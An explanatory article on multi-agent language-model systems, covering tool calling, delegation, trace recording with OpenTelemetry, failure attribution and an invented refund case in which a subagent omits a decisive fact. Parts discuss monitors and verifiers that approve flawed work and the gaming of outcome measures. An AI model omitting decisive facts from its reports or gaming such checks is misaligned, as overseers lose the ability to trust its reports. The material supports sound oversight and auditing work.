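# Interpreting and overseeing systems in which a language model coordinates tools and other models

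## How a language model coordinates tools and other models

A language model reads and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order, run a program or send an email. Since about 2022, developers have connected models to software that detects requests written in an agreed format, carries them out and returns the results. Many systems also let one model pass parts of a job to other models. Research assistants, coding assistants and customer-service systems often work this way. The person who receives the final answer usually sees none of the requests and intermediate reports behind it, and a mistake in any one of them can determine the outcome.

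The *orchestrator* is the language model that divides a task, decides which component gets each piece and combines the results. A *specialist* is a component, usually another language model with its own instructions, to which the orchestrator delegates a subtask. Developers mostly call this a subagent, and use "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop. A *tool* is a program the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. A *message* is whatever one component passes to another. Messages are text unless stated otherwise, though some experimental systems pass internal numbers instead, known as latent messages. A model's *context* is all the input it has when it produces an output.

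### One turn of the cycle

A language model coordinates tools by repeating a basic cycle, which Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *ToolOrchestra* for an orchestrator they trained at NVIDIA. The model reasons in text about the current state and plans its next action, then names a tool and fills in the arguments. The software around the model extracts that call, runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model starts again with the longer text. The run ends when the environment sends a termination signal or after 50 turns. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe the same loop as thought, action and observation. They say its main advantage over planning everything in advance is that, in its next round of reasoning, the model can take into account a result that contradicts what it expected.

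A *step* is one action by one component, which can be an output, a tool call or a delegation. A *trace* is the ordered record of all the steps in one run.

Within a run, the orchestrator has access only to its context. If a database returns a fact but the software does not add it to the context, or a specialist reads a fact but leaves it out of its report, the orchestrator cannot use that fact in its next decision.

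### How a description goes in and a call comes out

A model learns what a tool does from the *tool description*, which contains a name, an explanatory text and a format for the arguments. Anthropic's developer guide, *Define tools*, explains that the developer supplies these three items and Anthropic's software puts them in the prompt before the developer's own instructions. The guide calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. In its example of a stock price tool, the poor description is just "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one adds which exchanges the tool covers, that it returns the latest trade price in US dollars, when to use it, and that it provides nothing else about the company. Both could describe the same program, but the good one gives the model more information for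 deciding when to use it.

The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models clearly shows how text leads to action. Suppose the context contains a description of a weather function and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a private note that it needs the function. It then starts a new message with a header that names the function as recipient and specifies that the content will be JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. The content has one field, location, set to "San Francisco". The model ends the message with a special marker that means "call". When the software detects this marker, it stops generating, reads the recipient and the arguments, runs the function, and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a new message. It then runs the model again on the whole conversation, including the private note, and the model writes its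 answer.

The model writes requests to call tools but never executes them. OpenAI's *function calling* guide shows how a few lines of ordinary code do this, by looping over the calls in the model's output, comparing each name with a known function, parsing the arguments, running the function and appending the result. A developer can add a log, a permission check or a human approval between the request and its execution.

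A model's tool call can be wrong in form or in content. OpenAI warns that describing an output format in the prompt influences the model but doesn't guarantee the format, so developers who need a guarantee must constrain the text as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Tool reference* describes a setting for this, a "strict" property that ensures tool names and inputs fit the declared format. Neither company's mechanism checks whether the content is correct, so a correctly formatted order number can still belong to another customer.

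The same reference lists a property that keeps a tool's description out of the initial prompt and loads it only when a tool search returns that tool. To explain why a model did not use a tool, an investigator therefore has to know whether the tool's description was in the context at that step.

An orchestrator delegates to a specialist in much the same way as it calls a tool, but with a plain-language instruction instead of arguments. Zhu and colleagues see this as both the strength and the risk of delegation, because plain language is flexible and a person can read it, but no typed contract forces the orchestrator to include what the specialist needs.

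### From routers to teams

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) describes an early design, from AI21 Labs, for a model that hands work to other software. A router, which is a specialised neural network, sends each text to the "expert" module best suited to it. The experts include language models and conventional programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. If no expert fits, the router sends the text to a general-purpose model.

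Karpas and colleagues trained a model to pass arithmetic problems to a calculator, and found that the hard part was extracting the calculator's inputs from the text. After training only on single-digit numbers, the system got every addition right with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 9% of five-digit additions right. But when they trained the model on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy fell to about 16%. Every error came from passing the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

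The MRKL design was also meant to be interpretable, since the system could justify an output by citing the module that produced it ("1+1=2 because the calculator said so"). The experiment shows that this explanation is limited, because a calculator's result is a good reason to trust the arithmetic but isn't evidence that the sum was the one the user asked about.

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, replaced the trained router with a general chatbot. ChatGPT received a user's request and coordinated models from Hugging Face, a public repository, in four stages:

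1. Task planning. ChatGPT turns the request into a list of subtasks, each with a number, its arguments and the numbers of the subtasks it depends on.
2. Model selection. For each subtask ChatGPT picks one model from a short list, on the strength of the models' text descriptions, and writes a reason.
3. Task execution. The software runs the chosen models, in parallel where no dependency prevents it, and inserts earlier outputs where later subtasks need them.
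4. Response generation. ChatGPT reads the results and writes the reply.

In the second stage, ordinary code made part of the selection before ChatGPT did. The descriptions of all suitable models would not fit into the context, so the code filtered the repository by type of task and kept only the models with the most downloads. ChatGPT therefore could not choose a better model if it had too few downloads. Present-day systems have similar filters, so an account of why a system picked one component has to cover them as well as the model's own reasoning.

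### Anthropic's research system, and when several agents pay

By 2025 the components were themselves capable language models with their own tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such product in unusual detail. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It then creates several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel, each with its own context. They report their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to request more research. When it has enough information, a citation agent reads the documents and the draft report and attaches sources to claims.

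The engineers found that the lead agent's instructions to its subagents mattered a great deal. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The team then required every subtask to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions had also launched 50 subagents for simple queries, so the team added rules of thumb for effort to the prompt, ranging from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

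On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to this greater token use, citing BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence that coordination itself helps, and better evidence that dividing a broad search among several contexts is a workable way to use more computation.

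Anthropic has since become more cautious about using multiple agents. *Building multi-agent systems*, which it wrote for its customers, reports that teams spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked as well. It also reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The earlier figures, fifteen and four, imply a ratio of just under four, near the low end of that range. Anthropic recommends several agents in three situations: when material from one subtask would clutter the context for the next, when subtasks can run in parallel, and when a single agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. It found that dividing one piece of work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer worked badly. The agents lost information at each handoff, and in one experiment they used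 more tokens on coordination than on the work.

In the company's example of the first situation, a customer writes that an order is not working. Looking up the order would add more than 2,000 tokens of history to the support agent's context, so a separate agent does the lookup and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. In the sample code, the summary contains the order's status and purchase date. This keeps the support agent's context shorter, but the code also fixes in advance what information the support agent can get about the order. If the decisive fact is elsewhere in the history, nothing in the support agent's context will show that anything is missing.

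Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes this weakness. Information that one subagent finds and another needs has to pass through the orchestrator, and critical details are often lost in the summaries after several handoffs. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, rather than with agents that share a common store or subscribe to each other's announcements.

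Both guides also discuss the *verifier*, a component assigned to check the work of others before the system uses it. Anthropic likes the pattern because a verifier can often test a result without knowing how it was produced. The typical failure is that the verifier approves the work after only one or two successful checks. A verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything. Anthropic's remedy is to specify the required checks, including some with inputs that should fail.

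### What a delegation contains

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a subagent as a tool that the orchestrator specifies afresh for each subtask by filling in four fields, (I, C, T, M). I is the instruction, which includes the goal and the criteria for success. C is the context, made up of earlier findings the orchestrator selects to pass on. T is the set of tools the subagent may use, and M is the model that will do the work. The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask in this way or finish with an answer, and it never interacts with the outside world directly. The subagent receives only I and C, can use only T, and returns a summary of its result, any files or references, and error messages if it failed.

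This makes such a system easier to oversee, because each delegation leaves one well-defined object to store and inspect. It also lets designers test separately how much context to pass on, which most designs leave to habit. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from GAIA, a set of practical tasks that call for web searches and work with files. The system solved 43 questions (86%) with an instruction alone, 42 (84%) with the orchestrator's whole context added, and 48 (96%) with a selection made by the orchestrator. Selecting context plausibly helps, but the evidence is a difference of five or six questions, and the results for the whole context and the instruction alone differ by only one.

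With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, AOrchestra solved 80% of the 165 questions in the full GAIA validation set. The same model solved 49% in a plain single-agent loop, and the best competing framework solved 66%. AOrchestra cost an average of 79 cents per question, compared with 7 cents for the plain loop.

Components with separate contexts can still affect each other through shared resources. In the service that Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents, all the agents in a session share one file system and one set of stored credentials. One agent can therefore change a file that another reads without sending it a message, and a reviewer who reads only the messages would miss the change.

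### Who chooses the route

Systems differ in who decides which component acts next, and this affects how much an overseer can know before a run begins.

In a *fixed workflow*, a developer specifies the steps in advance as a graph, with branches for foreseen conditions, and ordinary software follows it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this makes it possible to trace a failure to a specific step with known inputs, test each step separately, and pause the run at a set point for human approval. However, the developer has to foresee the structure of the task, and for many tasks that structure becomes clear only as the work proceeds.

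A *prompted orchestrator* is a general-purpose model instructed to coordinate tools and other models. It decides which tool or model to use next during the run. This makes failures harder to diagnose, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to work out whether the fault lay in the division of the task, in a specialist's work or in the handoff between them, and reproducing a bad decision requires the exact context in which the model made it. Prompted orchestrators can also favor particular models. When Su and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf models as coordinators, GPT-5 sent most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the small open model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. They interpret the first pattern as a preference for models from the same family and the second as a tendency to use the strongest tool regardless of cost.

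The third option is an *orchestrator trained on final outcomes*. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many ways of coordinating and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 960 problems. For each problem, the Conductor writes three lists, which give the subtasks, the model assigned to each, and the earlier results each model may see. For one programming problem, it assigned one model to devise an algorithm and a second to implement it in Python, using the first model's answer. The reward is 0 if software cannot parse the lists, 0.5 if the workflow runs but ends in a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each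 relative to the others, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

During training, the Conductor began to use planners, verification and rounds of refinement, though no one had told it to plan or check work. It averaged 77.3% across seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of its workers.

Other rewards measure more than correctness. Su and colleagues give a failed run no reward, and score a successful one on cost, speed and the user's stated preferences among tools. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) uses a reward that combines task performance, cost and whether the plans are well formed and executable, and it trains only the orchestrator, not the models it directs. None of these rewards includes a term for whether a person can follow the reasons for the routing.

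The three kinds have begun to overlap. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a model draws up a graph of subtasks for each request, and a conventional scheduler executes it. Anthropic's current service has a similar feature called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results without the model's direct involvement. A person could in principle read such a plan before it runs, but Anthropic's service has no approval step before a run. A developer can instruct the model to describe its plan and wait for permission, though according to the documentation nothing enforces this.

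### The refund case

The following example is invented. It is small enough to hold in mind, and later sections return to it as the refund case.

1. The orchestrator reads a refund request and plans.
2. It asks the records specialist for the order.
3. The specialist queries the database, which returns "34 days old, reported defective".
4. It reports only "34 days old".
5. The orchestrator asks the policy specialist whether that is refundable.
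6. The answer is no, because the limit is 30 days; for defective goods it is 90.
7. A verifier, whose job includes checking the order record, approves the refusal.
8. The system sends the refusal email.

The customer was owed the refund. The specialist's report in step 4 is accurate but leaves out some words from the database's reply, so the customer receives a refusal based on a correct date and a real rule. Only someone who compares the report with the database's reply will find the omission.

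People responsible for such a system can approach the case in several ways. *Monitoring* means inspecting steps while the system runs. The *monitor* is a rule, program or model that can raise an alarm or block an action, and here it would have had to act before step 8. *Interpretability* means trying to explain why a system or model behaved as it did, using its messages, its responses to altered inputs, or its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer and position in the text. *Auditing* means that an outsider reconstructs and judges a run, and a system has *auditability* to the extent that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that.

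Two narrower procedures are useful for all of these. *Failure attribution* identifies the component and the step responsible for a failed run. A *counterfactual rerun* repeats the run with one message, input or action changed, to see whether the outcome changes. In the refund case, the obvious candidate is step 4. The rerun would restore "reported defective" to the specialist's report and repeat every later step to see whether the customer gets the money.

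## Recording what each component received, did and returned

To find out whether step 4 caused the wrong refusal, an investigator needs two texts from the run: the database's reply and the specialist's report. The customer gets neither, and the software discards both unless a developer has arranged beforehand to keep them. Running the system again may not reproduce them, because a later run may not repeat the earlier one. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the runs of each system in pairs. On average, 86% of the links between components that occurred in either run of a pair occurred in both. The order of the calls varied more. The longest sequence of calls that two runs had in common, allowing for gaps, averaged 65% of the length of the longer run. Only a travel planner whose agents took turns in a fixed order had the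 same sequence every time.

### Where to put the recorder

The procedure has four parts:

1. List every component and every channel between them. The refund case has an orchestrator, two specialists, a verifier, a database and an email service. Channels include delegations and reports, but also shared files, stored memory and the screen on which a person approves an action.
2. Intercept every call to a model at the interface where the software sends the context and receives the output. At any earlier point, other code may still add instructions or cut old messages. Intercept each tool call too, and save the tool's raw reply before a model condenses it.
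3. Give the run an identifier, and give each step its own.
4. Store with each step the identifier of the step that started it.

When another company hosts the model, even the request a developer logs at the model interface may differ from the exact text the model processed. For example, Anthropic's software adds the tool descriptions to the prompt.

Developers call the code that produces these records instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work of instrumenting one agent framework: finding places to attach the code, mapping the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. Each framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan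 and the code. Ready-made instrumentation also leaves many systems uncovered. Ma and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners preferred to build agent applications from scratch in 85% of cases.

### Nested spans, and calls that leave the program

Most tracing software stores a run as *spans*. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, start and end times, a status, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. In the traces that Anthropic documents for its coding tool Claude Code, spans link each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions that follow from it. The refund case would give a tree like this:

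```
handle refund request
├─ orchestrator: plan                (step 1)
├─ records specialist                (step 2)
│  ├─ model call: write query
│  ├─ database query                 (step 3)
│  └─ model call: write report       (step 4)
├─ policy specialist                 (steps 5 and 6)
├─ verifier                          (step 7)
└─ send email                        (step 8)
```

A parent identifier records what started an operation, but not where the operation's information came from. The orchestrator based its question to the policy specialist on the report from step 4, but nothing in this tree connects step 4 to step 5. To follow information through a run, the developer also has to store, for each message in a step's context, the identifier of the step that produced it.

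Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, gives two rules for systems with several agents. Each agent needs a distinct name, or its spans appear as "Unknown". The calling agent should record the handoff, and the agent it calls should record its own model and tool calls. The handoff then has its own entry even if the called agent fails before doing anything.

When one program calls another, it has to pass the identifiers along, usually using a web standard called Trace Context. The calling program adds a header to its request with a 32-digit identifier for the whole trace and a 16-digit one for the calling span. The receiving program reads the header, gives its own spans the same trace identifier and names the calling span as their parent. Tracing software can then join the two sets of spans into one tree.

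When a request passes from one company to another, the identifier can go with it, but each company usually keeps the spans it recorded, and the receiving company can ignore the header that carries the identifier. If an outside firm ran the records specialist, the shop would have the specialist's report, "34 days old", but would need the firm's cooperation to get the database's reply. The shop can at least save the exact request it sent and the response it received.

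### What the common standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI specify which spans a system should produce and how to name their fields. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, settings such as temperature, token counts and the reason the model stopped. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the tool's name, description and call identifier as recommended fields for a tool call.

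Both documents say that the instrumentation should leave out the instructions, the messages, and the tool's arguments and results unless the developer switches on content recording. With the default settings, the trace of the refund case would show that the records specialist queried the database successfully, but would not include the database's reply or the specialist's report. Even with content switched on, the text that a search added to the context may be missing, because the recommended minimum for each retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score.

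The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release there. Field names have changed. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The sample record in *MAESTRO* uses the old name, so a search for the new one would miss it. It helps to store the version of the conventions with any traces kept for a long time.

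Products have adopted the format anyway. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in October for traces from its model interface, hosted agents and developer kits. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export of data from its customer-service agents, including turns, messages, model calls and actions.

Two other standards define how components communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools on separate servers, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents on different systems send each other tasks. Both specify the format of messages, but the software at each end determines whether they are saved. An MCP tool call includes a request number, the tool's name and the arguments, and the reply contains the result and can indicate an error. Saving both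 gives a good record of the call, but not of the context in which the model decided to make it. A2A messages identify a task, give its status and carry its outputs. The protocol treats the remote agent as closed, so the caller gets no record of the tools or intermediate messages that agent used.

OpenTelemetry can fill part of this gap. According to Greptime, it has had conventions for MCP since version 1.39. Its general span for invoking a remote agent records the caller's side of a delegation, but the remote agent's operator still has to supply the record of that agent's own steps.

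### The record of step 4

A useful record of a step contains what the component received, what it produced, and enough about the component to set up the same conditions again. For step 4 of the refund case it could look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run, step, parent | Run 7f3a, step 4, started by step 2 |
| Component and version | Records specialist, version 12 of its instructions |
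| Configuration | Exact model version, temperature, output limit, available tools |
| Complete input context | The specialist's instructions; the description of the database tool; the orchestrator's request for the order; the specialist's query; the reply "34 days old, reported defective" |
| Sources of the input | Request from step 2, database reply from step 3 |
| Output | "34 days old" |
| Raw tool log | Query and reply as saved at the database connection: "34 days old, reported defective" |
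| Status | Completed, first attempt, no error |

A log of outputs alone would contain "34 days old", then the answer that the limit is 30 days, then the verifier's approval and the email. These entries are consistent, and someone who read them all would have no reason to doubt the refusal. The defect report appears only in the database's reply and in the specialist's input.

Recording the raw tool log as well as the context can help distinguish between faults, even though the two may overlap. If both contain "reported defective", the specialist left the words out. If only the tool log does, some software cut the reply before the specialist received it, and rewriting the specialist's instructions would not help. Similarly, the context of step 7 shows whether the verifier overlooked the order record or never received it. Experiments on failure attribution, which a later section covers, have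 measured how much worse diagnosis becomes when such inputs are missing.

The version fields need care because a developer may edit a specialist's instructions without renaming the specialist, so the same name can refer to different things over time. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider's name in a trace is a best guess, since hosting platforms can forward a request to another provider's model.

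### Failures without an error code

Software reports an error when a program crashes, a connection fails or a time limit passes. None of these happens in the refund case, where all eight steps finish normally.

Ma and colleagues sorted the failures of three of their systems on question-answering tasks and classed 75.17% as silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without any error signal. Incomplete answers made up 47.61% of all failures, wrong facts 27.66%, empty answers 15.96%, exceptions (errors that the program itself raised) 6.38% and timeouts 1.86%. The silent share nearly equals the first two categories combined, so the researchers seem to have counted empty answers as explicit failures, although an empty answer may not produce an error code. Exceptions and timeouts, which ordinary software detects, made up only 8.24% of failures.

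The systems ran on small models from 2024 and 2025, and one of those models, GPT-4o-mini, labeled the failures. The proportions could be quite different with current models. The pattern arises because ordinary software can check whether a step finished but usually cannot check whether a sentence is true or complete, and this limitation should still apply.

Status and timing are still worth recording, because text alone can also mislead. In one of the three systems, a component kept finding the right answer and the planning component kept rejecting it until time ran out. A reviewer who saw only the text might count that run as a success, because the text contains the correct answer.

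The MAESTRO format has separate fields for whether an operation completed and whether the run's answer was correct, wrong or of unknown quality. Another field marks an output as useless and gives the reason. A person or model has to fill in these fields, so the judgments in them may be mistaken.

### What is often missing

Records can easily miss retries, because the software around a model may repeat a failed call and pass on only the successful result. Ma and colleagues record the attempt number, its trigger (such as a timeout or a failed quality check) and the identifier of the previous attempt. In the refund case, if the records specialist had included the defect in a first report that a length check rejected, only the retry record would reveal it.

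When a model is unavailable, the software may fall back to another one, so the record should include the model requested, the model that answered and the rule that triggered the switch.

Approvals often happen on a screen that the tracing software does not cover. Anthropic's hosted agent service records a person's decision to allow or deny a tool call as an event with its own identifier, linked to the identifier of that call. To judge the decision later, an investigator also needs a record of what the person saw on the screen. In the refund case, someone who approved the email after seeing "34 days old, limit 30 days" would have made a reasonable decision on incomplete information.

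Long runs create another gap in the record because the software removes or summarizes old messages when the context nears its limit. The record should include the shortened context, what the software removed and the rule it followed. The recorder may also truncate long messages in its own copy, which OpenTelemetry permits. Unless the recorder marks each cut, a reader cannot tell whether text was missing from the model's context or only from the log.

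Frameworks can drop information before it reaches the recorder. Ma and colleagues found that LangGraph, a widely used framework, did not pass on token counts for calls that turn text into numerical representations, even when the provider supplied them. A developer can test for such gaps by putting a distinctive phrase into a tool's reply and checking that it appears in every record that should contain it.

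### Full text or structure only

Complete records can contain customers' names, medical details or business secrets, and they take up a lot of space. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's output as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Detailed recording can also slow the system down, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation of their tool.

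OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for handling instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is not to record them. Developers can also put the full text in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or wherever the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For systems in use, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then look at timings and errors without needing permission to read conversations.

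When text is stored separately from the spans, each developer has to invent a way to write the references, because OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common one. The code that uploads the text may change it first, for example to remove names, and the span may hold the changed version. This protects customers, but the developer should mark every change, because a filter that removes health information could remove the fact that decided a case.

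Anthropic took the structure-only approach with the research system described earlier. To protect users' privacy, its engineers monitored patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. This can reveal an agent that launches 50 subagents for a simple question or repeats the same search. It would not help with the refund case, because the structure there is exactly what the designer intended. MAESTRO also records message sizes, but these would only show that the specialist's report was shorter than the database's reply, which is expected of a summary.

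Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how business customers using its Microsoft Office add-ins can send the full text of prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs, along with document references, to a server they run. The customer then decides on encryption and how long to keep the data. This suits an organization that already has the right to hold those documents, but it protects employees' privacy less, because their employer now has their prompts.

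A business with limited storage could keep full text only for runs that end in a consequential action, such as refusing a refund or sending money. The recorder would have to hold the text of every run until the run ended, because a refusal at step 8 cannot be predicted at step 3.

### Declaring each step's inputs in advance

Another approach is to limit what each step can receive, so that there is less to reconstruct. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, present a planning language in which every step lists its inputs and the software gives it nothing else. A plan for the refund decision might look like this:

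```
<- refund decision
    <= apply the refund policy
    <- days since purchase
    <- reported condition
```

The line with `<=` names the operation and the lines with `<-` name data. The reader starts at the bottom. The condition and the number of days go into the policy check, which produces the decision. Each step gets an address such as 1.2.3 from its place in the plan. An ordinary scheduling program starts a step only when all its inputs are ready, and saves the state of the run after each cycle under a run identifier. A person can pause before a step, inspect or change its inputs, or start a new run from a saved state, which makes a counterfactual rerun much easier to set up.

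NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from steps that only move data, such as collecting items into a list or choosing a branch. Guan and colleagues argue that the second kind always behaves predictably, so a failure must come from a step that used a model. That goes too far, because a predictable step can pass on the wrong field every time if the plan specifies that field.

In the refund case, the plan above would have helped, because a records specialist that returned only the age of the order would have left "reported condition" empty, and the policy check would have had to wait. But it would have helped only because its author knew that the condition mattered. If the author had declared only the number of days, the software would have withheld the defect report from the policy check every time. Guan and colleagues present this isolation as an advantage, since a step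 that receives a summary cannot accidentally use the original document. An auditor could at least find such an omission by reading the plan.

Guan and colleagues tested NormCode by using it to add numbers of various lengths in different bases, which it did with 100% accuracy, and to run its own compiler. These tests show that the plans run correctly but do not measure whether an auditor finds faults faster. Guan and colleagues recommend the language for workflows with at least five model calls where someone must later prove what each step received. They advise against it for quick prototypes, simple chatbots and systems that must respond immediately. Like other fixed workflows, it is less suited to open-ended research.

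### How developers read the logs

A complete trace can contain hundreds of messages. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems about how they diagnose failures. These developers typically try to understand the run as a whole, then look for the faulty behavior, then interpret it in context. All eight found understanding the whole run mentally demanding. Some had to work out whether the agents had followed the plan, because the logs did not record it.

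Sheng and colleagues built a tool with three linked views. The top view lists the system's plans, the actions in each plan, and whether each action succeeded, failed or never started. Selecting an action opens a summary of its operations, and selecting an operation opens the original log. The tool produces the upper two views by prompting the agents to assess their own progress and having a model summarize what they did.

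Twelve developers tested DiLLS on failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. Each developer had 20 minutes to examine one run with DiLLS and 20 minutes to examine a different run with a plain chronological log. The researchers balanced the four runs across the two conditions.

| Measure | DiLLS | Chronological log |
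|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Share of failures that all three reviewers of a run found | 58% | 20% |

The differences in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped people most in finding impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice when reading one message at a time.

However, the researchers had no list of the true failures, so some of the additional findings may be wrong. The higher agreement could mean that three people found real faults, or that the same summary led them to the same places. The participants also did not repair the systems to test their diagnoses. The study is good evidence that layered summaries help people find more candidate failures in a fixed time, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses are more accurate.

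One participant's experience shows why the original log must remain available. The agents had revised their plan and reported progress, but she noticed that they had only found the same article again and still lacked the information they needed. When she opened the details, the agents appeared to have judged their progress without considering all their earlier results. A summary of the refund case could mislead in the same way if it marked the order lookup as completed, because a reader who trusted it would have no reason to open the database's reply.

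## Checking whether the text messages carry the needed information

Records let a person read how a system's components handed a job to one another. Several writers on AI safety see this as a reason to build systems from parts that communicate in text, because text is much easier for people to interpret than the numbers inside one large model. This argument holds only if the messages contain the information that determines the outcome. In the refund case, anyone could have read the report in step 4, but it left out the fact that mattered.

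### The argument for readable messages

In an essay on the "open agency model", Eric Drexler compares two ways to organize powerful AI. A single agent may form its plans internally, where nobody can interpret them. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and further agents carry out limited tasks with budgets and schedules. Plans have to pass between these roles, so they exist outside any one model. Drexler notes that the component receiving a plan must be able to interpret it, but that people can do so only "with caveats". He suggests rejecting plans with poor explanations. He also stresses that the scheme describes roles, any of which a very capable model could fill. Being able to read the plans therefore doesn't make the models themselves easier to interpret.

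*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, distinguishes supervising outcomes (judging a system by its results) from supervising process (judging whether each step is the right thing to do). In Ought's example, a system reviews literature by searching for studies, checking whether each is a randomized trial with an acceptable risk of bias, discarding those that fail and combining the rest. A reader can judge each step without knowing whether the conclusion will prove right. Ought argues that supervising process helps with questions whose answers take decades to arrive and removes the incentive to game a measure of success. It recommends limiting both the computation nobody can inspect and the uninterpretable information passed between steps.

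Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), argues that at a given level of capability, systems are safer the more they rely on language models doing understandable tasks through understandable interfaces, and the less they rely on larger models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, emphasize that language agents store their goals in a form people can read. Proposals for "externalized reasoning" apply the same idea to a single model, which writes out its steps before it answers. A later section covers whether the reasons a model writes are its real ones.

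All these versions share three premises:

- **What matters passes through the messages.** This fails if components also affect each other through a shared file, or if a model relies on something it learned in training and never writes down.
- **The messages contain enough.** This failed in step 4.
- **The receiver acts on them.** A model can receive a fact and then ignore or misread it.

Text can also carry meaning that a human reader does not see.

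A system that meets these premises can stop meeting them after further training. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on one measure by training all its parts together on the final result, and that the parts then lose their separate meanings. Its example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in which one network represents the position, a second predicts how the position will change, and a third estimates the value of positions and suggests moves. Joint training rewarded only useful and mutually consistent predictions, so the second network need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize, even though the design looks easy to interpret.

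A commenter on Christiano's post expected developers to train agents this way on complicated tasks and thought the results would be hard to audit. Christiano expected such training to add little. Developers have since trained orchestrators such as the Conductor on final outcomes, so any test of a system's messages is worth repeating after each round of training.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

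Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, study teams in which each agent holds a different part of the evidence. They identify three requirements:

- *Sufficiency* means that the form of the message can hold the information the decision needs.
- *Selection* means that the sender identifies the relevant evidence and sends it.
- *Utilization* means that the receiver correctly uses what arrives.

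In their simplest example, a customer orders a connector that comes in two types, A and B. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally likely, both in the order and in the delivery. Suppose each agent reports only its own estimate of the probability that the delivery was correct.

| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Correct delivery? |
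|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The reports are the same in every row, so no method of combining them can settle the question. Both reports are also correct, because the probability given only one connector's type is 50%. If the agents exchanged the connector types instead, they could determine the answer.

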